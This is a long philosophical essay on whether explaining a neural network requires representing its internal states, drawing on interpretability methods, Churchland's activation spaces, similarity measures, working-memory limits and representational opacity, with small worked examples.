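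The umbrella case may also not count against the requirement. The belief that it will rain is presumably an internal state of Lucie's sister, so Lucie's explanation does represent an internal state, though not in terms of neurons. Cappelen and Dever themselves want a theory that assigns meaning to "hidden" states such as beliefs and desires as well as to what people say. Countless different patterns of brain activity could go with the sister's belief, so the comparison shows that an explainer can do without the exact patterns, but not that she can do without any representation of what goes on inside.

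A strict behaviourist would object that "she thinks it will rain" is only a convenient summary of what the sister tends to do. On that view, the umbrella case would support explaining SmartCredit by its behaviour alone. But then nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the cases the summary covers, which is a weakness of any behavioural explanation of a large system.

### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

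Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Suppose a second network has the same three inputs as the musk deer network but only one hidden unit, with weights (1, −1, 0), no bias and no activation function, and flags an animal when this unit is above 0.5. It flags exactly the animals that have hooves and do not swim, so its outputs match those of the musk deer network in all eight cases. But fangs have no effect on its hidden unit, whereas they always raise hidden unit 1 in the musk deer network.

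"It flags animals that have hooves and do not swim" is equally accurate for both networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation *behaviourally faithful*, because it gives the same outputs as the network. They want explanations that are also *explanatorily faithful*, meaning that the steps match too. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a network M, over a certain range of data, to the extent that at each layer i

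sᵢ ≈ xᵢ

where sᵢ stands for the activations that E gives and xᵢ for those that M actually has.

Suppose someone explains the musk deer network by saying that hidden unit 1 detects hooves and has a value of 0.8 whenever an animal has them. This is off by 0.08 for the deer and 0.07 for the horse, which may be close enough. But for a hoofed animal that swims and has no fangs, the unit's value is 0.5, so the explanation is off by 0.3. The explanation is fairly faithful unless the data include hoofed animals that swim, in which case it is much less so.

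Whether an explanation is faithful matters most when someone interferes with the network. If an engineer disconnects hidden unit 2, the output total is just h₁, which is always above 0, so the musk deer network will flag every animal, including ducks. She could not predict this from the behavioural rule, even in principle, because the rule applies equally well to a network with no second hidden unit.

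Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and treat knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms as necessary for understanding its behaviour. They write about mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to work out the causal mechanisms inside trained networks. Matching the network's steps is a sensible goal for that field, but others who want to understand a network may not need to share it. The person who has checked all eight animals seems to understand why the musk deer network flagged the deer and not the duck, though she cannot explain how it did so or what would happen if someone damaged it.

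Their definition also doesn't require a perfect match. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. Both choices depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to nudge a network's behaviour can use a rougher match than someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe.

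Writing down every step of the calculation always gives a perfect match. This trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is seldom a *good* explanation, because it is long and not very illuminating. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore not enough for understanding, and how much of it an explainer needs depends on her question.

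### Changing a pattern to see what it does

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take a position between those who would explain a network by its training and those who want an account of every step. They argue that to explain what a network can do, researchers must intervene on its internal components and patterns of activation to find out which are responsible. In their view, inspecting a language model's objective, architecture or parameters does not reveal how it works, and neither does a complete mathematical description of the model as a single function.

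They rely on an account of causation developed by James Woodward and others. On this account, one thing directly causes another if some possible change to the first would change the second, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. A correlation between the two is not enough to show that one causes the other.

This rules out much of the evidence that might otherwise seem convincing. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Likewise, a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not that the network uses that information.

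The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for when a pattern in a network's internal states represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the network must use the pattern in a way that matters to its task, and it must be possible for the network to get the feature wrong. Probing addresses only the first condition.

In *activation patching*, researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activation with the stored value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer.

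Because the musk deer network uses a distributed code, someone who patches its hidden units one at a time might conclude that neither matters. If they run the duck through the network but replace hidden unit 1 with its value from the deer, the pattern becomes (0.88, 0.88). The output total is 0, so the network still does not flag the duck. Replacing only hidden unit 2 gives (0.12, 0.27) and a total of −0.15, and the duck is still not flagged. The network flags the duck only when both values come from the deer.

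It is also possible to remove one piece of information from a whole pattern. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a method called *iterative nullspace projection*. They train a probe to detect a feature, alter the activations so that the probe can no longer detect it, and repeat this with new probes until none of them succeeds. If the network then does worse at a task, it was probably using the feature. For a single probe with weights w, the altered pattern x′ is

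x′ = x − ((w · x)/(w · w)) w

In the musk deer network, the output unit can serve as the probe, with w = (1, −1). For the deer, w · x is 0.61 and w · w is 2, so the pattern (0.88, 0.27) becomes (0.575, 0.575). The duck's pattern becomes (0.50, 0.50). The output total is then 0 for every animal, so the network flags none of them. The deer and the duck still have different patterns, but the patterns no longer differ along w, the only direction that affects the output.

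Ravfogel and colleagues applied a version of this method to the language model BERT to find out how it makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. In "the boys that the teacher praised are happy", for example, "are" has to agree with "boys", not "teacher". They altered BERT's activations so that they wrongly encoded whether a word was inside a relative clause, then measured the model's errors. Millière and Buckner treat the resulting changes as evidence that BERT uses information about where relative clauses begin and end.

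This partly answers Green, who objected that removing a unit from a connectionist network does not make it fail in a specific, predictable way, as removing a rule from a grammar does. That may well be true of units, since distributed networks tend to get gradually worse as they lose them. But removing a *feature* that is spread over many units can cause the kind of specific failure Green was looking for.

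The evidence has limits. No animal produces the pattern (0.575, 0.575) in the musk deer network, so the network's response to that pattern may reveal little about how it normally works. Interventions on large models can have the same problem. Millière and Buckner require that an intervention's effects not come simply from pushing the network into unfamiliar states, but this can be hard to rule out. They also acknowledge that showing a model uses a feature falls well short of understanding the model as a programmer understands a program, and that many of the more detailed results come from small models.

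On this view, the explainer has to represent some of what goes on inside the network, but only under a description such as "the part of the pattern that marks a word as inside a relative clause". A computer can handle the exact numbers.

### What it takes to grasp a state

The grasping premise is plausible only for some kinds of representing. Recording a network's states is clearly not enough for understanding. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 units each, and the bank lets Lucie watch the numbers pass from one layer to the next until the network outputs 550. When she asks what one of the numbers, 13,483, means, the bank can't tell her. She has seen a complete record of her case but understands it no better than before.

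A written description is not enough either if she cannot use it. Freeborn's account of understanding helps to say what else she needs. He developed it to ask whether deep learning systems understand the things they make predictions about, but he intends it for humans as well, so it can also apply to a person who is trying to understand a network. On this account, someone understands a property of a system if four conditions hold:

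- She has an adequate model of some aspect of the system.
- The model tracks the property, and she has not just memorised examples of it.
- Stable links connect the parts of the model to parts of the system.
- She can use the model to work out, at least roughly, what the property will be.

Freeborn often calls this an "internal model", meaning a model inside the person who understands, not a model of the network's internals. The model has to be of the network, but whether it must include the network's activation patterns depends on which property the person is trying to understand. The rule about hooves and swimming seems to be an adequate model for understanding which animals the musk deer network flags. But to understand what happens when an engineer disconnects a hidden unit, a person needs a model that includes hidden units.

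The account also allows the model to simplify or distort the system, as long as the model is good enough for its purpose. In the kind of understanding that Freeborn discusses most, the model only has to preserve the relations that matter to the property. Replacing the pair (h₁, h₂) with the single number h₁ − h₂ preserves everything that matters to the output and discards the rest.

Understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets and could predict where they would be by filling in the gaps. Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force. Kepler understood something about the planets' motion without knowing about the force, but Newton understood more. Perhaps someone who knows only a network's behaviour is like Kepler, and someone who also knows which internal patterns produce it is like Newton.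 If so, understanding a network *well* requires representing its internal states, which is a weaker claim than the original conclusion that any understanding requires it.

Freeborn allows models that are not in words or symbols. A physicist catching a ball does not solve Newton's equations, but her brain has learned some regularities in how balls move, which Freeborn counts as tacit understanding. Churchland's prototypes could also count as tacit models. If "represent" covers tacit models, the grasping premise remains true, but it no longer follows that the explainer must be able to describe anything.

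The explainer does not re-create the network's state in any of these cases, and Jackson's thought experiment about Mary helps to show why this is unnecessary. Mary has never seen red, but she knows all the physical causes of what people do. If a man stops his car at a red light, she can explain exactly how the light led him to press the brake, and what he would have done if the light had been green or his retina had lacked a certain pigment. When she finally sees red, she may learn what it is like, but it is hard to see how this could improve her explanation of why he stopped.

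Re-creating a state does not explain anything by itself. An exact copy of SmartCredit, given Lucie's data, would re-create every activation, but that would not help the bank tell her why she got 550.

Between people, however, something like re-creation can be useful. Lucie can imagine thinking that it will rain, notice that she would want an umbrella, and so understand what her sister did without describing any state of her sister's brain. This probably works because their brains are so alike. Lucie cannot imagine being in the states of SmartCredit's hidden layers, so to learn why it gave her 550, she needs somebody to describe what those layers are doing in terms she can use.

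## Whether weights, patterns or regions explain what a network does

Someone who looks inside a network must still choose whether to describe its weights, its activation patterns, the regions into which training has divided its activation space, or the path its activity takes through that space. Each description allows different predictions, and Churchland himself hesitated between two of them.

### Weights and partitions

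In *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, Churchland claims that someone who knows how a network partitions its activation space may be able to predict what it will do in the short term, but cannot predict how the partition will change with experience. He argues that predicting this change requires knowing the weights, because two networks with nearly the same partition can learn differently from the same new example.

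Two very small sonar networks, P and Q, have different weights but compute the same function. Each has one input, one hidden unit and one output in a chain, with no activation functions, so the output is a × b × x, where x is the input and a and b are the two weights. Each reports a mine when its output is above 2. P has the weights 1 and 4, and Q has the weights 2 and 2. Both compute 4x, so both report a mine whenever x is above 0.5.

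An engineer now trains each network on one echo, x = 1, for which the output should have been 5, not 4. The usual learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error, the input and the *other* weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, P's weights become 1.4 and 4.1, and Q's become 2.2 and 2.2. P now computes 5.74x and Q computes 4.84x. The border has moved to 0.35 in P and 0.41 in Q, so P reports a mine for an echo of 0.38 and Q does not.

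Elsewhere in the same book, Churchland gives the partitions a larger role. He writes that people react to the world in similar ways because their activation spaces are "similarly partitioned", not because their synapses match one by one. McCauley finds a tension between the two passages. Churchland also says that the partitions are the closest thing in the brain to a conceptual framework. If so, McCauley argues, a good account of conceptual change cannot play them down as much as Churchland seems to in the first passage.

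The two passages mostly explain different things. P and Q both reported a mine at 0.6 because they had the same border, and this explanation applies equally to a third network with weights of 8 and 0.5. They gave different outputs for 0.38 after one lesson because their weights were different. Explaining the change properly requires the borders to show what changed and the weights to show why it changed by that much.

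For a large network, though, it is a little misleading to say that the weights are enough to predict how the partition will change. A computer can make the prediction by running the training, but a person who reads through millions of weights will learn almost nothing about where the borders will go.

### Single units and groups of units

A partition can also hold for networks that nobody has examined yet. Churchland and Sejnowski describe finer divisions within NETtalk's broad one between vowels and consonants. Among the vowels, all the letter-sound pairings that used the letter a fell together, as did those for e, i, o and u. The consonants grouped more by sound than by spelling, so the points for "p" and "b" were close together.

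Every copy of NETtalk grouped the vowels this way, whatever its starting weights, though the finer grouping of the consonants varied. The copies performed about equally well, but their individual units responded very differently. Someone who has worked out what unit 37 does in one copy therefore doesn't know what unit 37 does in another, but can predict that a new copy will separate vowels from consonants.

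Even within one network, the input a unit responds to most strongly can be a poor guide to what the unit does. Churchland and Sejnowski discuss a second network, built by Lehky and Sejnowski, which works out how a surface curves from the shading in an image. Its hidden units helped calculate the curvature of the surface between boundaries, not detect the boundaries themselves. Yet after training, they responded best to bars and edges at particular angles. Cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond in much the same way, and many researchers had assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects.

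Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that an investigator cannot tell what a unit does just by recording which inputs excite it, and must also look at where its output goes and what effect it has there. The same caution applies to regions, since neither cluster analysis nor a probe shows that the network uses what the investigator has found.

### Descriptions that hold only approximately

In 1988 Paul Smolensky argued that describing a connectionist system with ordinary concepts and rules, such as "it adds *-ed* to form the past tense", is generally only approximate. On his hypothesis, a complete and precise description is possible only at the level of the individual units and their numerical activity. He compared the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics, with the symbolic description giving a rough account of the large-scale structure and the numerical one an accurate account of the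 fine structure.

*Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (van Gelder, 1991) discusses a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to produce the past tense of English verbs. The network could give the right form for "bid", an irregular verb it had never received. The *-ed* rule can't explain this, because it predicts "bidded", and adding a list of exceptions to the rule doesn't help, because "bid" was not among the verbs the network had learned. The better explanation is that irregular verbs that sound alike often form their past tenses alike. The input pattern for "bid" is close to the patterns for irregular verbs that sound like it, and the network processes neighbouring patterns in similar ways.

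According to de Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, accepting Smolensky's view may mean accepting a much lower standard of understanding. The physicist Lord Kelvin said that he understood a thing once he could make a mechanical model of it. Connectionists build working networks but, as de Sousa puts it, "in effect boast" of not knowing exactly how they work. Perhaps they can understand a network only in principle, as people understand how an object falls through the air. People know that gravity, wind resistance and friction explain the object's path, but they cannot measure them all well enough to predict where it will land.

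De Sousa contrasts minds with gases. Physicists can understand a gas's pressure even though nobody can follow every molecule, because the statistics of the molecules account for the pressure completely. If Smolensky is right, no such exact link exists between the numerical description of a mind and the conceptual one. People will presumably go on using concepts to describe themselves anyway. De Sousa infers that "in some strong sense we can never understand ourselves".

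That conclusion seems too strong. Classical mechanics is only approximately true, yet an engineer can use it to understand why a bridge stays up. She also knows roughly where it fails, at very high speeds and very small scales. People who have a rule for what a network does seldom know where the rule fails. Nothing in the *-ed* rule indicates that "bid" will be an exception, and finding out requires testing the network or looking at its patterns. Not knowing where the rule fails limits their understanding more than the fact that the rule is approximate.

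Some descriptions, such as "the network treats neighbouring verbs alike", fall between a rule of grammar and a list of unit activities. De Sousa may be right that people's existing concepts will never fit a network exactly, but a description simpler than the full list of numbers might still fit.

### Paths through activation space

The past tense network goes from input to output in effectively a single step. Many other networks pass through a series of states, and van Gelder argues that connectionists explain these by what he calls *dynamical explanation*. They treat each state as a point in a space and describe how the system moves from point to point. A pendulum is the classic example. Two numbers, its displacement and velocity, fix its state, and a simple equation gives its path.

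A car engine can be explained by what parts such as the carburettor and cylinders do, or by how variables such as temperature, pressure and engine speed affect one another. Van Gelder notes that a mechanic can remove the carburettor but not the revs per minute. He thinks that ignoring the parts is a necessary simplification for neural networks because their parts are so numerous and so alike.

His examples include the networks that John Hopfield described in 1982, whose activity settles into a stable state. Suppose such a network has three units, each with a value of 1 or −1, and every two units are joined by a connection of weight 1. The units update one at a time. Each adds up what it receives from the other two and takes the sign of the total, or stays as it is if the total is 0. From the state (1, 1, −1), the third unit receives 2 and changes to 1. Units 1 and 2 receive 0 and don't change,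 so the network ends at (1, 1, 1) whatever the order of the updates.

Any state with at least two units at 1 ends at (1, 1, 1), and all the others end at (−1, −1, −1). Van Gelder would say that the network settled at (1, 1, 1) because it began in that point's "basin of attraction", the set of states that lead to it. This explanation would be the same if all the weights were 5 instead of 1.

A map of the network's paths can't be used to predict what happens if somebody cuts the connection between units 1 and 2, though. Each of these units then receives input only from unit 3. From (1, 1, −1), the network will still go to (1, 1, 1) if unit 3 updates first, but it will go to (−1, −1, −1) if units 1 and 2 update first. Van Gelder accepts that explaining *why* a system follows certain paths may require a further account of its parts, but he denies that explaining its behavior by those paths depends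 on having that account.

In larger networks, researchers usually see only part of the path the network's state takes. Jeff Elman trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence. To find out how it did this, he used principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to choose two informative directions in the space of its hidden units. He then plotted the network's state along these directions as each word came in. The plots suggested that the path recorded the structure of the sentence so far, which would explain how the network could predict the next word. Van Gelder says that a set of such plots gives "at least a glimmer of understanding".

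Two states that look close together on such a plot may be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out. Anyone who relies on a few plots therefore has to check their explanation against the network's behaviour or other views of the space.

### When two networks are in the same state

What it means for two states to be similar is fairly clear within one network but much less clear across networks. The copies of NETtalk all had 80 hidden units, but those units played different roles from copy to copy, so comparing the copies' activation patterns unit by unit would have been pointless.

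Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this question in 1992 as an objection to Churchland's theory of meaning. On that theory, as they understood it, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore argued that two people have the same space only if its dimensions are the same and mean the same for both. But deciding whether two dimensions mean the same, they argued, is just as hard as deciding whether two concepts do, so the theory has explained nothing.

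Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, describe two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. Most people would say the two have much the same concept of Nebraska, but a theory that defines similarity only within a single space gives no way to tell how similar the concepts are, or whether they are similar at all.

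Churchland's answer is to ignore the dimensions and compare the distances. As Fujiwara explains, anyone can check whether two maps show the same town by turning one of them, enlarging or shrinking it, and laying it over the other. Activation spaces allow something similar. If L₁ is the distance between two prototypes in one space and L₂ is the distance between the matching prototypes in the other, then the similarity of the two spaces is

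Sim = 1 − average of |L₁ − L₂| / (L₁ + L₂)

where the average covers all the matched pairs. Identical arrangements score 1.

Suppose two networks each have prototypes for dogs, wolves and cats, at these distances:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Difference ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| wolf–cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.143 |
| dog–wolf | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.048, so Sim is about 0.95. The calculation doesn't use the number of units in either network or what any unit responds to, but it requires the two maps to be at the same scale. If every distance in a third network were twice the corresponding distance in A, the arrangement would be the same, but Sim would be only 0.67 without rescaling.

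Networks A and B have a high similarity score of 0.95, even though A places wolves closer to dogs than to cats and B places them halfway between. Someone who wants to know how the two networks would classify an unusual wolf might care more about this difference than about anything the networks have in common. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about similarity in general. They observe that a landscape with a tiger in it may be very like one without, and that tigers rely on this resemblance to hunt. Things are always similar in some respect, and a single score cannot show whether they are similar in the respect that matters.

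Another difficulty is that Network B's dog and cat prototypes could change places without altering any of the distances, so the arrangement alone does not determine which point stands for dogs. Churchland could reply that this happens because the network has only three prototypes. A space with hundreds is unlikely to be so symmetrical, just as two maps of a real town usually fit over each other in only one way. That is plausible, but then the arrangement determines what each point stands for only if the space is rich and irregular enough.

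### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tested whether different networks arrive at similar spaces. Their measure also relies on distances. They feed the same inputs to two networks, calculate the distance between every pair of hidden patterns within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. The shared inputs identify which points match, and the scale of the spaces doesn't affect the correlation. For A and B, the correlation is 0.87.

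They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had measurements of the light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in several ways, as though each encoding came from a species with different eyes. One set of networks received 12 decimal numbers for each sample, another received the same 12 numbers as strings of binary digits, and a third received them as smooth bumps of activity spread over several units. A fourth set received only the sample's place in the list, from 1 to 627, which was still useful because the list was in order of colour.

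There were five networks for each encoding, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. Networks with the same encoding had very similar spaces, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings of the measurements were still above 0.8. They were somewhat lower between these networks and the ones whose input gave only a sample's place in the list.

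Some of this agreement was already in the inputs. Before any learning, the decimal and bump encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The networks that received only list positions are a better test, because their inputs had almost nothing in common with those of the other networks.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The rest developed very similar spaces whatever their size, with an average correlation of 0.93 among networks with the same encoding. The hidden patterns had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the inputs, so they were not just copies of them. But the correlation fell to about 0.3 between networks that received the measurements and networks that received list positions. Laakso and Cottrell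 think this was probably because they trained the networks for less time.

More training might have closed the gap, but the experiment did not show that it would. The results are good evidence that networks with the same inputs and task will develop similar spaces despite different weights and sizes, but weaker evidence that networks with very different "senses" will do so. The task also had only five categories, which leaves fewer ways for the spaces to differ than in a network that handles thousands.

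### Dimensions without labels

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that it answers a different question. Each dimension of a *neural* space is the activity of a unit, while each dimension of a *semantic* space is a property that something can have, such as the width of a nose. Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces. Fodor and Lepore argue that even if they could show that two brains were in similar neural states, someone would still have to show that similar neural states have similar meanings.

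They also ask what gives the dimensions of a semantic space their meaning, since their position in that same space cannot. Churchland seems to accept that the answer is a causal relation to the world, so that a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it. But then the concept of a dog could get its meaning from a causal relation to dogs, and distances in the space would not be needed to explain it.

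This is a serious problem for Churchland's theory of meaning, but it matters less to someone who only wants to understand a network. If she has explained how one network sorts colours, and a second has nearly the same arrangement of states, she has some reason to expect that her explanation will also apply to the second. If blue lies closer to purple than to yellow in both, she can predict without a theory of meaning that both will be more likely to confuse blue with purple than with yellow.

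Jesse Prinz's objection affects her more directly. Because he took concepts to consist of features, he concluded that anyone who compares two spaces needs a way to label their dimensions. According to Fujiwara, Churchland had already argued that the dimensions may have no labels. In a network that recognises faces, the input that most excites a hidden unit can be a pattern as complex as a whole face rather than a single feature such as a long nose. Another network may divide its space in the same way with units that respond most strongly to quite different patterns. Churchland allows that a unit might respond to something as simple as the distance between the pupil and the eyebrow.

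Explainers usually want to understand recognition, even if Churchland could again answer Prinz by separating it from meaning. Suppose a network mistakes a photograph of Ann for one of her sister. The regions show that Ann's photograph fell on the wrong side of a border. To work out whether it would have fallen on the right side had Ann raised her eyebrows, the explainer has to know in which direction raised eyebrows move the pattern. The distances between prototypes do not give that direction, which was also Bill's trouble with the horseshoe crab.

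A label such as eyebrow height can apply to a direction through the space even if it applies to no single unit. Researchers who work on large models now spend much of their time looking for such directions.

### Similar spaces and different mechanisms

Neuroscientists took up the comparison of distances to test computer models of the brain against recordings of activity in real brains. As Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) point out in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, it is hard to say which units of a model correspond to which parts of a recording. Their method, much like Laakso and Cottrell's, avoids this problem by measuring how strongly the patterns for different stimuli differ within each system, then comparing those differences between systems.

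A close match between two networks can be misleading. Suppose one network sorts fruit by colour and another sorts it by shape, and both are tested on bananas and tomatoes. Each network puts the bananas in one tight group and the tomatoes in another, and the groups are the same distance apart in both. The networks match perfectly because every yellow fruit in the sample is long and every red one is round. Testing a round yellow grapefruit would reveal the difference, since the first network would group it with the bananas and the second with the tomatoes.

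Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn about similar mistakes. Studies comparing primate visual systems with deep neural networks have produced contradictory results, and the researchers show that this could happen because people draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism from similarity scores. An investigator can reduce the risk by choosing inputs that separate the properties she has thought of, but she can do little about properties she hasn't considered.

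Investigators can also choose how much of the geometry to compare. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) proposes moving from exact distances towards topology, which is roughly a matter of which points are neighbours. In the example of the dogs, wolves and cats, suppose that two prototypes count as neighbours if they are less than 0.7 apart. Wolves are then neighbours only of dogs in network A, but of both dogs and cats in network B, a difference that was not visible in the score of 0.95. But with a cut-off of 0.9, the two networks have the same neighbours, so the investigator still has to decide which differences she cares about.

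In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argue that today's large models are converging on a shared way of representing the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether the items closest together in one model's representation space were also closest together in the other's. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more of these nearest neighbours with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean complete agreement, and they leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

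If large models do converge, researchers could reuse much of what they learned from explaining one model to explain the next. However, this convergence is in which inputs the models treat as similar, and two networks can match in that respect while computing their answers differently.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, studies small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by taking a point's position and giving its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures, and the outputs matched almost perfectly.

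The hidden units of the bred networks divided up the picture in an orderly way, while those of the trained networks were a jumble. Changing one weight in the bred skull network could open and close the skull's mouth, but similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture. The researchers suspect that large models are similarly disordered and that this makes them worse at learning new things. Experiments on networks that each draw one picture cannot show that.

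Someone who only wants a picture of a skull can use either network. An engineer who plans to train one of them further needs to know which one she has. She can't tell from the picture, just as she couldn't tell from the borders of P and Q that they would disagree after one round of training.

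## How much of a network's state a person can represent

A person who has a description of a network's states may still be unable to use it, either because it has too many parts to think about together or because its parts match no concept she has. A list of ten thousand temperatures is too long to think about all at once, even though every entry makes sense. When Lucie saw the number 13,483 inside the network that scored her credit, she could easily keep it in mind, but she had no concept for what it represented.

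### How many variables people can reason about

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can consider together. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading the kind of data used. They looked at bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and had to choose the wording that correctly described each graph.

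The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If icing increases this difference in preference, the interaction is three-way, and describing it requires thinking about freshness, flavour and icing together.

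Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars, a four-way 16 and a five-way 32. Because more bars might be harder to read whatever they show, Halford and colleagues compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also takes 8 bars, and a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers suggest that four variables is about the limit.

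According to a news release (2005) from the University of Queensland, where Halford worked, the participants' confidence also fell. The release warns that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving something out, and so make the wrong decision. Someone explaining a network could easily do the same, and might still think the simpler account was complete.

Even the first hidden unit of the musk deer network contains a three-way interaction. In animals with hooves, fangs raise the unit's activation by 0.15 if the animal does not swim and by 0.23 if it does. In animals without hooves, the two figures are swapped. Fangs therefore have a larger effect in swimmers if the animal has hooves, and a smaller one if it doesn't. With two more inputs, the unit could have a five-way interaction.

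Luckily, nobody has to think about the unit like this. Before the activation function, its total is

2 × hooves − swims + fangs − 1

and each input changes the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. A person can take the inputs one at a time, add them up and then apply the function. Both descriptions give the same activations, but only the first makes her consider three variables together. The limit applies to the variables that a description forces someone to combine, and a better description may force her to combine fewer. This gets harder in a deep network, because each layer adds up the results of the previous layer's activation functions and then applies its own.

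Studies of working memory, which holds information while people use it, give similar numbers. Nelson Cowan argues in *The Magical Mystery Four* that young adults have a central memory store limited to three to five meaningful items. Juan Pascual-Leone's model puts the limit at seven units. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to find out why the two estimates differ, and say researchers still debate how to measure the limit. Both limits are far below the thousands of units in a layer of a large model, but a single meaningful item can contain a lot of information. For example, most people can remember the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as a single year.

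### Recognising what one cannot reason through

According to McCauley, Churchland estimates that a typical prototype vector in a human brain contains information on at least 10⁸ elements. If Churchland is right, people regularly use patterns with a hundred million components, even though experienced researchers cannot manage five interacting variables.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Participants in Halford's experiment had to keep each variable in mind and relate it to the others, whereas a person recognises a friend's face without thinking about the elements of the pattern in their own brain.

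Churchland's estimate suggests that size alone does not stop people from *recognising* very complicated states if they get enough practice, and a layer with a few thousand units is much smaller than 10⁸. Even if the estimate is accurate, though, it doesn't show that a person can represent a network's state. A brain may have enough cells to carry a pattern and still never have learned to produce it, let alone to connect it with anything the person knows.

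An experiment in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) may help explain why reasoning is so much more limited. People remembered lists of words and then had to recall one chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list, and very rarely gave a word that had not been on it. Oberauer concludes that longer lists impair memory for *bindings*, the temporary links between each item and its place, but not memory for the items themselves.

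If Oberauer's conclusion holds for people who interpret networks, whom he did not study, an engineer looking at a display of a network's activity might recognise seven familiar features and then lose track of which one was active in which layer. She would know what was in the network's state but not be able to work out what would happen if one feature moved. She recognises features using links she has built up over years, but to reason about a new case she has to make new links and keep them in mind.

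### States that match no familiar concept

The other difficulty, which can arise with a single number, is that a representation's features may "not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) discuss such representations in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* and ask whether some of them are permanently unknowable. Ratti (2026) explains the idea and replies to it in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*.

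Paul Humphreys had earlier called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if her nature prevents her from knowing everything relevant about it. A long computer simulation could be opaque in this sense because it has too many steps. *Representational opacity* concerns what a network's states stand for, and Ratti gives two reasons for it. The states are implicit, so people have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed, so nobody can match them part by part with things in the world, the way scientists can with most of their models.

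In one of Ratti's examples, a psychiatrist helps engineers choose the features a network will use, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, so every feature means something to her. Alternatively, the network can learn its own features by passing a small filter over the scan and taking a weighted sum of the pixels in each region. A filter with the weights −1 and 1, for example, subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The result is large at the edge of a bright area, so the filter can fairly be called an edge detector. But a filter with nine weights learned in training may respond to something for which psychiatry has no term, even though the arithmetic is simple.

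*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) defends a stronger claim, that these models' ability to represent things is largely global and doesn't break down into stable local parts. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a concept that fits one part of a state. The claim allows for exceptions, and there seem to be some, such as the part of BERT's activations that marks relative clauses. There may also be more than one kind of opacity to explain. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds and asks which of five common properties of deep networks are sufficient for each.

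Ratti's main reply is that opacity is a problem for some scientific goals but not others. Biologists who want to explain a cancer look for a mechanism. To use a network for this, they would have to match its parts with genes, proteins and processes, and then match the relations between them. Ratti thinks this is impossible, because networks that predict well have too many parts. But biologists can also use a network to sort tumours into molecular types, and check its classes against clinical and laboratory measures, without interpreting its states.

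This is a good defence of using opaque networks, but it does not show that anyone understands them. The biologist who checks the classes has reason to trust them, though she may not know why the network put a particular tumour in its class. Ratti notes that the networks influence what biologists aim for. Because the tools are good at prediction and poor at explanation, biologists who rely on them may come to value prediction more.

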